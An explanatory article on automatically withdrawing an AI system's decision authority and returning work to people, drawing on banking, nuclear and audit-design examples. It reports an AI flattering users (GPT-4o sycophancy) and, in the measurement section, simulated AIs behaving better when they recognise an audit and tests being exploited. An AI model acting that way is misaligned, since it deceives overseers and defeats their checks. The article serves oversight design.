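# Automatic rollback of AI authority to a human-runnable state

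## What does it mean to roll back an AI system's authority?

Automatic rollback of AI authority is a proposed safeguard for organisations that let AI systems make decisions or take actions on their own. The organisation chooses a measure, such as the share of the AI's decisions that turn out to be wrong, and sets in advance the worst value it will accept. If an audit finds a worse value, the AI automatically loses its permission to act. People then take over the work, using the most recent arrangement they have shown they can run without the AI. Most experience with such triggers comes from banking, nuclear power, aviation and electricity grids rather than from AI.

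Authority here means what an AI system may do without a person's approval, while capability means what it is able to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual study of how AI could contribute to catastrophe, makes a similar distinction. An organisation can give broad permissions to a system that performs poorly on long tasks, or closely supervise a highly capable one. A rollback changes the system's permissions but not its capability, so people can still use the same AI for lesser jobs.

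In an invented example, an electricity grid control room receives 300 switching requests a day from field crews, each asking permission to open or close a piece of equipment, for instance to take a line out of service before repairs. An AI system approves the requests without anyone checking them first. The room still has ten qualified controllers who could do the job instead. Each needs 20 minutes to check a request properly, so each can check 24 in an 8-hour shift, and all ten can check 240 a day. This is the room's manual capacity, the amount of work that qualified people can do without the AI, and it is 60 a day short of what comes in. The room can safely leave at most 180 requests waiting. If the controllers took over with an empty queue and spread their shifts around the clock, the queue would grow by 60 a day and reach that limit after three days.

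### Shutdown, override, model rollback and authority rollback

Several terms for taking control back from an AI system differ mainly in who does the work afterwards, though people use them interchangeably.

Shutdown stops the AI altogether, along with any harm it was doing, but doesn't determine who takes over its work. In the control room, 300 requests a day would keep arriving with nobody assigned to them. At a steady rate, the queue would reach 180 in a little over 14 hours.

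An override button lets a person stop or reverse a particular action. For example, a controller who notices a bad approval can cancel it while the AI carries on with the other 299 requests. The button only helps with errors that somebody notices, and pressing it doesn't change the AI's permissions.

Model rollback replaces an AI model with an earlier version of itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing an update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Staff watched early use for two days and by Sunday had concluded that the behaviour was wrong. Late that night they changed the system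 prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with a user's messages, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they started a full return to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

None of this returned any work to people. An older model took over the conversations, and OpenAI's staff made the decision themselves after looking at the evidence. This was a reasonable remedy for a chatbot. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first short statement on the episode, put the number of weekly users at 500 million, far too many for human staff to answer. The update had also introduced the fault, so removing it fixed the problem. A control room that went back to last month's model would get the same benefit if that model was sound. But if the grid had changed and the AI had not kept up, an older version would be no better and might be worse.

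Authority rollback returns an AI system's permissions to an earlier, narrower set and gives the work back to people. In the control room, the controllers would again decide on each request. The AI might keep running and offer its opinion, but it could no longer open or close anything. An operator can combine the measures, for example by returning the requests to the controllers immediately and then taking the time to find a better version of the model.

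### A ladder of authority

Authority comes in degrees, and a ladder with four rungs is enough to describe most arrangements.

| Rung | What the AI may do | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| Action without review | Act alone in every case; people can read the record afterwards | The AI approves all 300 requests |
| Action within limits | Act alone in a defined class of cases and pass the rest to a person | The AI approves routine requests; controllers decide the others |
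| Action with approval | Prepare an action and carry it out once a person has agreed to it | The AI drafts each approval and sends it after a controller signs |
| Advice only | Recommend, with no means of carrying anything out | A controller reads the AI's view, decides, and issues the approval |

Rollback means moving down this ladder. How far down depends partly on how much work the controllers can handle. Suppose the control room moves its AI from action without review to action within limits, and lets it keep the 100 most routine requests. The other 200 go to the controllers, who can handle 240 a day. Suppose instead that the control room requires a controller's signature on all 300. Ten controllers working eight hours have 4,800 minutes a day between them, or 16 minutes for each request, but a proper check takes 20. They will either fall behind or check less carefully. If they check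 less carefully, the signature becomes a formality and the AI is in effect still acting without review.

The smaller step also has a weakness, because an audit that finds the AI's judgement unsound is a reason to doubt the 100 routine approvals too, unless the fault clearly lies elsewhere. Moving down one rung counts as authority rollback, but it does not yet enable people to run the service without the AI.

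The ladder also records only what the AI has permission to do, which can differ from how much influence it has. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI support for managers' decisions, applies the distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole made in 1997 between formal authority, which is the right on paper to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. An AI system that chooses which options a manager sees, and how the trade-offs look, can acquire real authority while the manager still signs off on decisions. A controller who has spent two years approving whatever the AI recommended may hold every formal right on the bottom rung and still have no independent view of the grid.

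### The parts of the mechanism

Automatic rollback has four parts: a measurement, a threshold, an automatic withdrawal of authority, and a state people can return to. If one part is missing, the safeguard fails even if the others work, and how it fails depends on which part is missing.

The GPT-4o update went wrong in a way that OpenAI had not measured. Most of the company's tests before release looked good, including a trial with a small number of users, who liked the new model. But none of the tests tracked sycophancy, so no rule could have reacted to it.

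The case also involved a missing threshold. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no prior rule for how much such a warning should count. It weighed the warning against the favourable numbers and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. A decision about withdrawing authority, rather than releasing a model, would have run into the same difficulty. An audit threshold is a value of a measured quantity, fixed in advance, beyond which the AI may not keep its present authority. Without one, people have to argue about how bad is too bad each time a bad sign appears. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even on the basis of indirect measures or testers' impressions, but somebody still has to judge whether an impression is serious enough.

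Automatic withdrawal depends on a non-discretionary trigger, a rule that starts the rollback once the AI has breached the threshold, without anyone having to decide. If an organisation has the measurement and the threshold but no such rule, a breach produces a report, and the AI keeps approving requests until somebody reads the report and acts on it.

A human-runnable state is an arrangement of staff, skills, tools, data and workload in which people have shown that they can run the service without the AI. People can easily assume it exists, but it is probably the hardest part of a rollback to provide. The invented control room lacks one because its ten controllers can handle only 240 requests and the crews send 300. On paper, thirteen controllers would be enough, since they could handle 312, and ten would be enough if the crews sent no more than 240. Either arrangement would still have to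 pass a realistic test to qualify. Without a human-runnable state, a trigger can work perfectly and still do harm. If it removes the AI on Monday and the queue reaches its limit on Thursday, the managers must choose between accepting an unsafe backlog and restoring an AI that their own audit found unfit.

A safe hold is a stable condition in which no new consequential action takes place until someone has taken over. In the control room, every switch would stay where it was and the requests would wait. A hold can allow time for a handover but cannot replace it, because a hold with nobody working through the queue lasts about 14 hours, as long as a plain shutdown.

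No adopted law or deployed system appears to combine all four parts. No full survey of statutes and operating procedures has confirmed this, and an operator could have such an arrangement without publishing it. The individual parts are easier to find. For example, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, distinguishes moving to a backup system from shutdown, but leaves any emergency order to an official.

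### The worry behind the idea

Any organisation that deploys a faulty AI system has an ordinary reason to want to roll it back. The case for preparing the rollback in advance and insisting that people can actually use it draws heavily on a broader argument about dependence.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its economy, culture and governments without any AI system seizing it. They argue that these systems serve human interests tolerably well today partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly, though less visibly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and it cannot antagonise all of them for long. If AI does the work instead, the government no longer depends on them, and people have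 less to bargain with when they try to steer it. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue rather than taxes, which can be less responsive to their citizens.

Nobody has to intend this outcome. A firm that insists on close human oversight is slower and more expensive than a competitor that does not, so firms are under pressure to hand over more. Even before AI takes over a task, the expectation that it will gives workers and employers less reason to put years into learning it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people is a further reason to automate. On this view, one part of society can't be counted on to rescue another, because companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence the state and public opinion.

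Kulveit and colleagues' point about formal control is the part of their argument most relevant to rollback. They describe a country in which politicians still make the decisions in name, but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Oversight boards remain, but struggle to exercise real control over the systems that carry out policy. The same thing can happen in the control room, where the manager has the right to take approvals back from the AI on any day. Suppose six of the ten controllers retire and the company does not replace them because it sees no need. The manager would still have that right, but it would be nearly worthless, because the remaining four can handle only 96 requests a day and the queue would pass 180 in less than a day.

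The main reply is that institutions delegate all the time and can take authority back. Legislatures hand decisions to central banks and regulatory agencies that know far more about their subjects than the legislators do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, takes administrative law as a model for this reason. Agencies also have more expertise than the courts that oversee them and may drift from their original goals, but the law has developed rules about when a legislature may delegate, what it may delegate, and which procedures keep an agency in line. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone does not establish a permanent loss of control, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacements for the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain why people would lose all of these.

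*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, takes the objection further. It argues that a gradual process gives people time to notice and respond, possibly with AI's help. If AI systems are aligned, meaning roughly that they do what the people they serve would want, people with formal power should be able to keep it, and the more likely danger is that power becomes concentrated among a few people. The notes also question whether handing decisions to AI is a loss at all, given how flawed human decision-makers are. On that view, a rule that returns authority to people could make decisions worse.

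These replies seriously weaken the idea that delegation inevitably leads to disempowerment. They are less reassuring about any particular institution, because they assume it can still revoke what it has delegated. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that delegation to a central bank or an agency works because the delegating body can monitor the agent, assess its performance and withdraw the mandate. An AI that understood its overseers far better than they understood it would undermine the monitoring. Even without such an AI, the control room can lose the power to revoke through retirements alone. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026), which approaches the question from education, concludes that a hospital, court or public agency can adopt AI and preserve human capacity only if it maintains that capacity as part of the system.

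The disagreement is therefore largely about whether institutions will maintain an ability that they seldom use and that costs money every year. Kulveit and colleagues reason from incentives and historical parallels, and present no measured case of an organisation that tried and failed to take work back from an AI system. Their argument is a reason to check whether a given control room could do so, but it is not enough to predict the result.

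Kulveit and colleagues are also doubtful about limits on AI autonomy, the kind of remedy that includes rollback. Such limits usually give up something valuable, and the more they give up, the stronger the incentive to get around them, so the researchers expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps, though perhaps important ones. In the control room, that incentive would be strongest just after a rollback, when the queue is growing by 60 requests a day and an AI that could clear it is standing by.

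## Why make the trigger automatic instead of leaving it to judgement?

The pressure to bring an AI back after a rollback also affects the decision to start the rollback. Promising to stop causes managers no immediate trouble. Once an audit finds a breach, stopping the AI means a growing queue, overtime and angry field crews, while the harm from leaving it in place may never come. Managers who have to answer for the queue will probably find reasons to wait for another audit, and an automatic trigger takes that decision away from them.

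A well-known argument from economics suggests that giving the decision to an impartial official would not be enough, because self-interest is not the only problem.

### Time inconsistency

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a well-meaning and well-informed policymaker who picks the best action at each moment can end up with a worse result than one who follows a rule. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, because it would have to pay for dams and levees to protect them. It can announce that it will not protect any houses, but once they are built, protecting them is the better choice. People know this, so they build, and the government pays. A law against building there would have avoided the expense.

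Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan made in advance is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. The government in the example loses because people act early on what they expect it to do later. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness is not the cause, since the government considers the whole future each time it decides.

Their two-period version shows where the loss arises. Let x₁ and x₂ be what people do in the first and second periods, π₂ the policy in the second period, and S the benefit to society. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people's behaviour responds to policy. A policymaker who waits until the second period takes x₁ as settled and chooses π₂ so that

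∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

A policymaker who could commit in advance would add another term to the left-hand side before setting it to zero:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁)

The factor ∂X₁/∂π₂ is how much people change their behaviour today because of the policy they expect tomorrow. If it is zero, or if that early behaviour doesn't affect the benefit, waiting to decide does no harm. Otherwise, a policymaker who waits ignores the effect that the expected policy has on the benefit through people's early behaviour.

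In the control room, the early behaviour is staffing. Suppose the managers first decide whether to employ ten controllers or thirteen, and a regulator decides after a breach whether the AI loses its authority. The table gives invented figures for the harm that follows a breach.

| Controllers employed | Harm if the AI stays in charge | Harm if people take over |
|---|---|---|
| Ten | 20 | 50 |
| Thirteen | 20 | 5 |

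The three extra controllers cost 3 on the same scale. If the regulator finds only ten controllers after a breach, it will leave the AI in charge, because that does 20 in harm rather than 50. Managers who expect this have little reason to hire anyone, so the harm is 20. If managers know that the AI will lose its authority whatever happens, and that they will have to answer for the chaos, they have a strong reason to hire three more people. The total is then 8, with 3 for staff and 5 for the handover. Even though the regulator in this example is impartial and makes the right decision on the day, the result is worse than under the rule.

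The same figures are calculated as if a breach were certain. If its chance is below one in five, the extra staff cost more than the rule saves. The rule also works only if the managers believe in it and act on it. If they don't, the trigger produces the worst result in the table, a rollback to ten controllers who cannot cope.

### What happened in banking

Kydland and Prescott wrote about inflation and taxes, but economists have applied the idea more widely. Money and Banking's introduction to the subject, *Time Consistency*, also covers prudential regulation, the rules meant to keep banks sound. A regulator may threaten to close weak banks, but when one gets into trouble, giving it more time may look better.

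American bank regulators once had wide discretion over how to deal with troubled banks, and they preferred to work with them informally. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a review by GAO, the audit agency of the U.S. Congress, looked at 72 cases of banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. Capital is roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before depositors are at risk. In about half the cases, supervision had neither improved the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying problem. GAO judged, with the benefit of hindsight, that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72. It proposed a "tripwire system" that would tie forceful action to specific unsafe practices.

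In December 1991, Congress passed a version of this idea called prompt corrective action, which sorts banks into five categories by their capital. The table gives the ratios in force during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2010 and the main consequences under the U.S. Code. Total capital and Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' equity, are percentages of the bank's assets weighted by risk. Leverage is Tier 1 capital as a percentage of unweighted assets.

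| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Leverage | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | No corrective action |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | No corrective action |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days, and faces limits on growth |
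| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | The regulator must take at least one step from a list that includes forcing a sale of shares and dismissing executives |
| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | – | The regulator must generally close the bank within 90 days |

A bank needs to meet all three ratios to be in one of the top two categories. It becomes critically undercapitalised when its tangible equity, a strict measure of the owners' stake in the bank, falls to 2% of total assets or less.

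Only part of this is automatic in the sense of leaving no room for discretion. Some provisions bind the bank directly, such as the ban on paying a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised. Others require an official to act but allow some choice about how, so Congress mainly took away the regulators' option of doing nothing.

The financial crisis was the law's first hard test. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) tracked the 569 banks that fell into the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 had failed and 223 were still undercapitalised or on the official list of problem banks. Another 46 had merged or dissolved at little or no cost to the deposit insurance fund, which repays customers when a bank fails, and only 30 were open and out of trouble.

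The law aims to keep losses to that fund as low as possible, and all 270 failures caused a loss. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that failed without ever entering the process. After allowing for the banks' condition before they failed, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

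Much of the trouble came from the law's use of capital as its trigger. A bank's loans usually go bad well before the losses reduce its capital, so by the time the bank crosses the threshold it may be beyond saving. Nearly half of the banks failed after two quarters or fewer below the threshold. In 40% of the 270 failures, the first action under the law came when the bank was already significantly or critically undercapitalised. The regulators told GAO that the law was not designed for such a steep economic decline. Federal Reserve OIG (2011), a review by the central bank's inspector general, concluded that regulators had applied the law appropriately but that its reliance on capital had inherent limits. An AI audit that counted only accidents would have a similar weakness.

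An advantage of discretion is that a person can consider more than one ratio. The regulators did have better information, but they often did little with it. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5% had been on a regulator's watch list within two years of failing, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Yet among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no enforcement action outside the capital rule until the last 180 days before failure. That share fell to about 22% for later failures, so the regulators improved as the crisis went on.

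Automatic action came too late because it was triggered by a measure that was slow to show problems, but people who had early warnings often waited to act. GAO proposed considering more triggers based on earlier signs of trouble. Of the 29 specialists it surveyed, 23 wanted to modify the law, and only one wanted to abolish it without a replacement.

GAO's comparison of losses also leaves out what may be the law's main benefit. It covers only banks that failed, so it misses any that stayed healthy because they feared the rule. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, told GAO that banks often hold more capital than they need to stay clear of the thresholds. Kydland and Prescott's argument predicts this effect on early behaviour, though the officials' impression is weaker evidence than a measurement. Regulators also said that the law helped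 state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to give them more time.

That pressure remained for the largest banks. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that a large bank short of capital was more likely than a small one to get financial help or extra time. An AI system that a whole region depends on would probably get similar treatment, whatever its rule required.

### What happens in a nuclear plant

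Nuclear regulation works on a shorter timescale and uses several kinds of limit. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* requires every American plant's licence to set safety limits for important quantities in the reactor. Automatic devices must correct a problem before the reactor reaches one of these limits. If the reactor exceeds a limit, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agrees.

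The licence also sets limiting conditions for operation, which are the lowest equipment performance levels at which the plant may safely run. If the plant no longer meets one, the operator must shut down the reactor or take the remedial action the licence allows. Failing to meet one of these conditions is closer to an AI audit finding, because either may be serious without being an emergency.

A plant might have two emergency cooling pumps, either of which could do the job alone. The limiting condition requires both to work. An NRC letter to plant operators explains that such conditions generally exist so that the plant can still cope if one component fails. At noon on Monday, the operators discover that one pump is broken. The plant can still cool the reactor, but it has no spare. The required action is to repair the pump, and the completion time is, say, 72 hours. The plant keeps running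 if the pump works again by noon on Thursday; otherwise, the operators have to begin shutting down.

Suppose the second pump also breaks, and the specification doesn't cover losing both. NRC's *Limiting Conditions for Operation*, taken from one plant's specifications, has a general clause for situations like this. The unit must reach hot shutdown within 8 hours, with the nuclear reaction stopped but the system still hot, and cold shutdown within the next 30 hours. The engineers set these deadlines before anything had broken, when they had no repair bill to worry about and no customers waiting for power.

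The time limits can still be wrong in a particular case. On Thursday morning the repair team may need only one more day, and shutting down could be more dangerous than waiting. NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023), part of the agency's enforcement manual, explains that a reactor is safest when it is running at power or fully shut down. Moving between the two can add risk. Suddenly losing the plant could also strain an unstable electricity grid.

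In these circumstances the plant can ask for a notice of enforcement discretion, by which the NRC agrees not to enforce a particular requirement for a short time. The manual uses a simple formula to estimate part of the risk:

added probability of core damage = (yearly rate with the equipment out of service − normal yearly rate) × extra time in years

If the normal rate is 1 in 100,000 a year and the broken pump raises it to 5 in 100,000, one extra day adds a probability of about 1 in 9 million. That has to be weighed against the risk of a shutdown and restart. The plant must also take compensatory measures, such as stopping other maintenance, and show that the delay will not increase the net risk.

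The NRC can refuse a request, and it will consider one only if the plant could not reasonably have avoided the situation and there is no time to amend the licence. The manual warns against planning to ask for a notice once something breaks. The notice does not change the licence, so the original rule applies again when the extra time runs out.

This arrangement keeps the rule while allowing for its mistakes, but it would be harder to apply to AI. The NRC can compare two risks because engineers have detailed models of how reactors fail. Few organisations could comparably quantify the risk of letting an AI system make faulty approvals for one more day. A reactor can also stay in cold shutdown while other plants supply the power, whereas the control room can hold safely for only 14 hours.

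### Promises by AI companies and governments

AI companies have also promised to stop, though these promises concern developing AI rather than handing its work back to people. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, used to commit the company to pausing if safeguards did not keep up. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in 2026. OpenAI paused some of its work in August and September 2026, but made that decision after incidents had already happened.

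A company can have respectable reasons for giving up such a commitment. If it pauses alone, its competitors may carry on, and the world may be no safer. But the risk of losing ground to competitors also makes a promise to stop hard to keep, and a company that writes its own rule can rewrite it when that risk becomes clear. In the bank and nuclear examples, the organisation that has to stop does not control the rule.

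OpenAI's pauses are some evidence for leaving the trigger to judgement, because the company stopped despite strong commercial reasons to continue. They are less reassuring about timing, because a pause after an incident can limit further harm, but an audit threshold is meant to catch the problem before the incident.

Governments can also change their minds. *AI policy must fail gracefully*, an Asterisk essay on the design of AI law, argues that rules are brittle if they depend on the cooperation of whoever is in office. It notes that the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI in its first week. On this view, a duty is more durable when it is written into a statute, though a bad rule is then harder to correct.

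### What judgement can do that a rule cannot

People who write a rule cannot foresee every situation in which it will apply. Suppose an audit of the control room finds too many bad approvals on the morning after a storm has brought down lines across the region. Crews are sending 900 requests a day instead of 300. The threshold may have been sensible for an ordinary week, but taking the AI away that morning could leave hospitals without power. Nuclear regulation allows for such emergencies by letting a plant depart from its specifications without asking first if it must act immediately to protect the public.

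An automatic rule can make a general crisis worse. One industry group told GAO that the capital rule does this by stopping banks from drawing on their capital in a downturn, when they most need it. Others worried that investors would avoid a troubled bank if they expected the regulator to close it.

An automatic trigger will also repeat the same mistake every time if its threshold is badly chosen. The control room's auditors might happen to draw a sample full of unusually difficult requests. An experienced controller could see that the AI had done no worse than a person would, but the trigger would respond only to the total. Correcting a threshold can take years. When GAO reported in 2011, the capital thresholds had not changed since they took effect in 1992, despite two decades of research on their weaknesses.

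An automatic trigger also makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. If a repair crew gets hurt because its request sat in a queue after a rollback, everyone in the control room can blame the rule, whereas a manager who had made the same choice would have to explain it. The answer is to make people responsible for the rule and the preparations it depends on, including the choice of threshold and the decision to employ ten controllers. The U.S. Code partly does this for bank failures by requiring an inspector general to investigate whenever a failure costs the insurance fund more than a set amount, normally $50 million since 2014. The report must explain why the loss occurred and examine how the regulator supervised the bank.

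These objections are good reasons to let somebody make exceptions. They do not show that this should be the manager who gains from keeping the AI running. They also do not show that the AI should keep its authority while people argue about an exception, unless the rollback itself would be dangerous.

### An automatic default with a limited waiver

A middle course is to start the rollback automatically unless a named outside body publicly grants a waiver for a limited time. The banking law comes close to this. A regulator who wants to keep a critically undercapitalised bank open beyond 90 days must document why that would be better, and the FDIC must agree. The decision lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes it again.

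The conditions tighten over time. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it first reached that state, the regulator must appoint a receiver to take it over. The only exception is for a bank that is solvent, improving and following its approved plan, and the heads of both agencies must certify that they do not expect it to fail. Officials can still delay closure, but they must personally vouch for the bank to do so, and the bank is closed if they do nothing.

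The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that the Asterisk essay supports, also limits what an official can achieve by doing nothing. If the U.S. Department of Labor has not decided a whistleblower's complaint within 180 days, the whistleblower can take it to federal court. The essay concedes that a hostile department could still issue a rushed or poorly reasoned decision before the deadline, but the department would then have taken a position on the record.

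For the control room, the outside body could be the electricity regulator. If an audit found a breach, the AI would lose its authority unless the regulator published a waiver with its reasons. The waiver might last 72 hours and require the controllers to check the 240 riskiest requests each day, leaving the AI with the other 60. A banking official has months to decide, but the regulator would need staff who could decide within hours, because the queue reaches its limit after three days.

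A waiver also brings back the flood plain problem. A regulator that finds only ten controllers will grant the waiver, and managers who expect this will again save the cost of three more. Refusing requests over avoidable problems, as the NRC does, would discourage them, but in the control room a refusal would cause the harm the regulator wants to prevent.

One solution is to grant the waiver but penalise the operator for needing it. If the chance of a breach is one in four and the extra controllers cost 3, hiring them is cheaper as long as the penalty is sure to follow a breach and is more than 12. The penalty could also fall on the people who made the staffing decision. Under the banking law, a significantly undercapitalised bank cannot pay its executives bonuses without the regulator's written approval, and the regulator can have those executives dismissed.

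## What should be measured, and where should the threshold sit?

An automatic trigger responds to a number, so it can fail if the number is poorly chosen. American banking law used capital as its trigger, but capital fell too late to save many banks. The operator of an AI system can choose from at least six measures. They differ in how quickly they reveal trouble, and someone who wants to avoid a rollback could manipulate any of them.

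| Measure | How late it shows trouble | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in a sample of decisions | Days or weeks, because auditors need enough cases | The operator offers easy cases, or the AI behaves better when it recognises an audit |
| Actions outside the permitted scope | Almost immediately, if software logs every action | The operator widens the scope on paper |
| Missing audit records | Within hours | Staff fill in the gaps afterwards |
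| Drift in inputs | Often before any errors appear | The operator redefines what counts as normal |
| Rate of human overrides | Weeks or months, and perhaps never if people stop checking | Managers discourage staff from overriding the AI |
| Failed tests of the human fallback | At the next test, which may be months away | Managers hold the test on a quiet day with their best staff |

The error rate is closest to what the operator cares about, but it depends on what the auditors divide by. Suppose the control room's AI makes 21 errors in a week's 2,100 decisions, and the auditors catch two of them. The 19 they miss are 0.9% of all decisions but 90% of all errors. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) compares the two measures and finds that dividing by all decisions is the less stringent standard. An operator who sets a limit of 1% therefore also needs to specify the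 denominator.

The mix of test cases matters just as much. In a simulation from *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026), operators declared which kinds of cases their AI would face, and auditors tested it on that mix against a failure limit of 5%. When operators faced no penalty for a misleading declaration, they nearly always tilted it towards easy cases. An AI whose true failure rate was over the limit then passed 45.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% under honest declarations. A large enough penalty for declaring a mix that differed from the real traffic brought the pass rate down to about 0.2%.

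An AI could also behave better when it recognises that it is being audited. In another of deVadoss's simulations, an AI with a true failure rate of 6% cut its failures by 60% whenever it recognised a test. If it recognised every test, it passed 74% of audits. He proposes drawing the sample from real work and keeping it secret. The auditor picks requests at random, publishes a scrambled version of the list that nobody can read or alter, and judges the results afterwards. With this method, the same AI passed 0.2% of audits. All of these figures come from simulations that used no real AI model, so they illustrate how the mechanisms work rather than how often operators or AI systems cheat.

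Drift in inputs means the requests no longer resemble those the AI handled when it was tested. It can give an early warning, but the change may be harmless. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) describes a monitor that audited more decisions when the inputs changed. After a harmless change, it kept auditing almost all decisions. A modified version, which updated its baseline once the evidence indicated low risk, eventually audited fewer than 1%. Drift is therefore a better trigger for extra audits than for rollback.

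Human overrides are harder to interpret. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses AI "judges" that score the output of other medical AI systems. If clinicians disagree with a judge more often, the cause may be a change in the judge, the patients or the system being scored. A low override rate is also ambiguous, because a controller who cancels no approvals for a month may be working with an excellent AI or may have stopped checking its decisions.

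Of the six measures, only fallback tests cover the people who would take over. A failed test shouldn't trigger a full rollback, because that would give all the work to people who have just shown they cannot do it. It could instead require the operator to hire staff by a deadline and give the controllers as many requests as they can handle in the meantime.

Signals that cost less to collect than real outcomes may miss failures that checking those outcomes would catch. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) simulates a company that releases software changes based on offline tests. In the simulation, the tests stopped predicting real results because the system had learned to exploit them. Checking the real results of 40% of releases detected this in 96% of runs, while a monitor that used only the experiments the company was already running detected it in 1.7%.

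### Weighing a mistaken rollback against a missed fault

An audit can make a fault more or less likely but rarely proves one, so the operator has to decide how much suspicion is enough. Let p be the probability that the AI is faulty. Let L be the extra loss from continuing with a faulty AI instead of handing over its work, and let C be the cost of an unnecessary rollback. Continuing costs pL on average, while rolling back costs (1 − p)C. Rolling back is cheaper when

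pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + L)

If L is 90 and C is 10, the operator should roll back once the probability of a fault exceeds 10%. Most rollbacks near that threshold will turn out to be unnecessary, but the rule is still right because a missed fault is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

An unnecessary rollback does more harm when people are less able to do the work. If the control room's ten controllers lose practice and need 30 minutes for each check instead of 20, they can handle only 160 requests a day, and the queue reaches its limit in about 31 hours instead of three days. If this raises C from 10 to 90 while L stays at 90, the operator should roll back only when the probability that the AI is faulty reaches 50%, rather than 10%.

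In practice L would fall at the same time, because a clumsy handover also does harm when the AI is faulty. Suppose a handover does harm H whether or not the AI is faulty, and a faulty AI does damage D. Then C is H, L is D − H, and the threshold is H/D. Once H exceeds D, no audit result can justify a rollback. The regulator who found only ten controllers in the earlier staffing example was in this position.

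This is a strong reason to fix the threshold early, while people are still in practice. An operator that recalculates it every year will find a good case for loosening it each time, and each calculation may be correct. But the operator's neglect has made a rollback more disruptive, and loosening the threshold rewards that neglect by making a rollback less likely.

A fixed threshold can also lead to the worse choice if C rises well above the value that the threshold assumed. Suppose C has risen to 90, the threshold is still 10%, and an audit puts the probability of a fault at 18%. Under the rule, the operator must roll back, with an expected loss of about 74, although continuing has an expected loss of about 16. An operator who fixes the threshold therefore also needs to keep testing whether people can still take over with C near its original value.

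Regulators can miss this cost if they count only the AI's failures, because that count doesn't depend on how much the human fallback costs. In another of deVadoss's simulations, the AI's failure rate jumped from 2% to 20% halfway through 2,000 tasks, and the fallback failed 1% of the time. Automatic withdrawal cut the average number of failures from 220 to 41, but it did more harm than good overall if each task done by the fallback cost more than 19% as much as a failure.

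### Turning an audit into a trigger

Suppose auditors check 200 of the control room's 2,100 decisions each week, chosen at random, and the AI loses its authority if they find six or more errors. At 20 minutes a decision, this takes about 67 hours of skilled work a week. If q is the AI's true error rate, the chance of a rollback in any week is

1 − Σ (from k = 0 to 5) [200!/(k!(200 − k)!)] × qᵏ × (1 − q)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

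An AI with a true error rate of 1% meets the operator's standard, but it will still be removed because of an unlucky sample in about 1.6% of weeks. If its error rate rises to 4%, the audit has about an 81% chance of detecting the increase each week.

One control room would have a false rollback about once every 62 weeks, which seems tolerable. A company with 100 such sites would have more than 80 a year. If all the sites run the same model, the company could combine their samples and make chance errors much rarer, but one breach would then remove the AI everywhere at once.

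The cost rule can explain why the trigger should be six errors rather than five or seven. Suppose the AI's error rate is either 1% or 4%, and before the audit there is a 2% chance that it is 4%. That chance rises to about 5% if the audit finds five errors, 18% if it finds six, 47% if it finds seven and 78% if it finds eight. The trigger should be the lowest number of errors that raises the probability above C/(C + L). The table shows how the trigger changes as C, the cost of a rollback, increases with L fixed at 90.

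| Cost of an unnecessary rollback | Probability needed | Errors needed | Weekly chance of catching a 4% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 6 | 81% |
| 30 | 25% | 7 | 69% |
| 90 | 50% | 8 | 55% |

Raising the trigger from six errors to eight makes the audit miss the faulty AI in nearly half of all weeks.

### Adding up small signs

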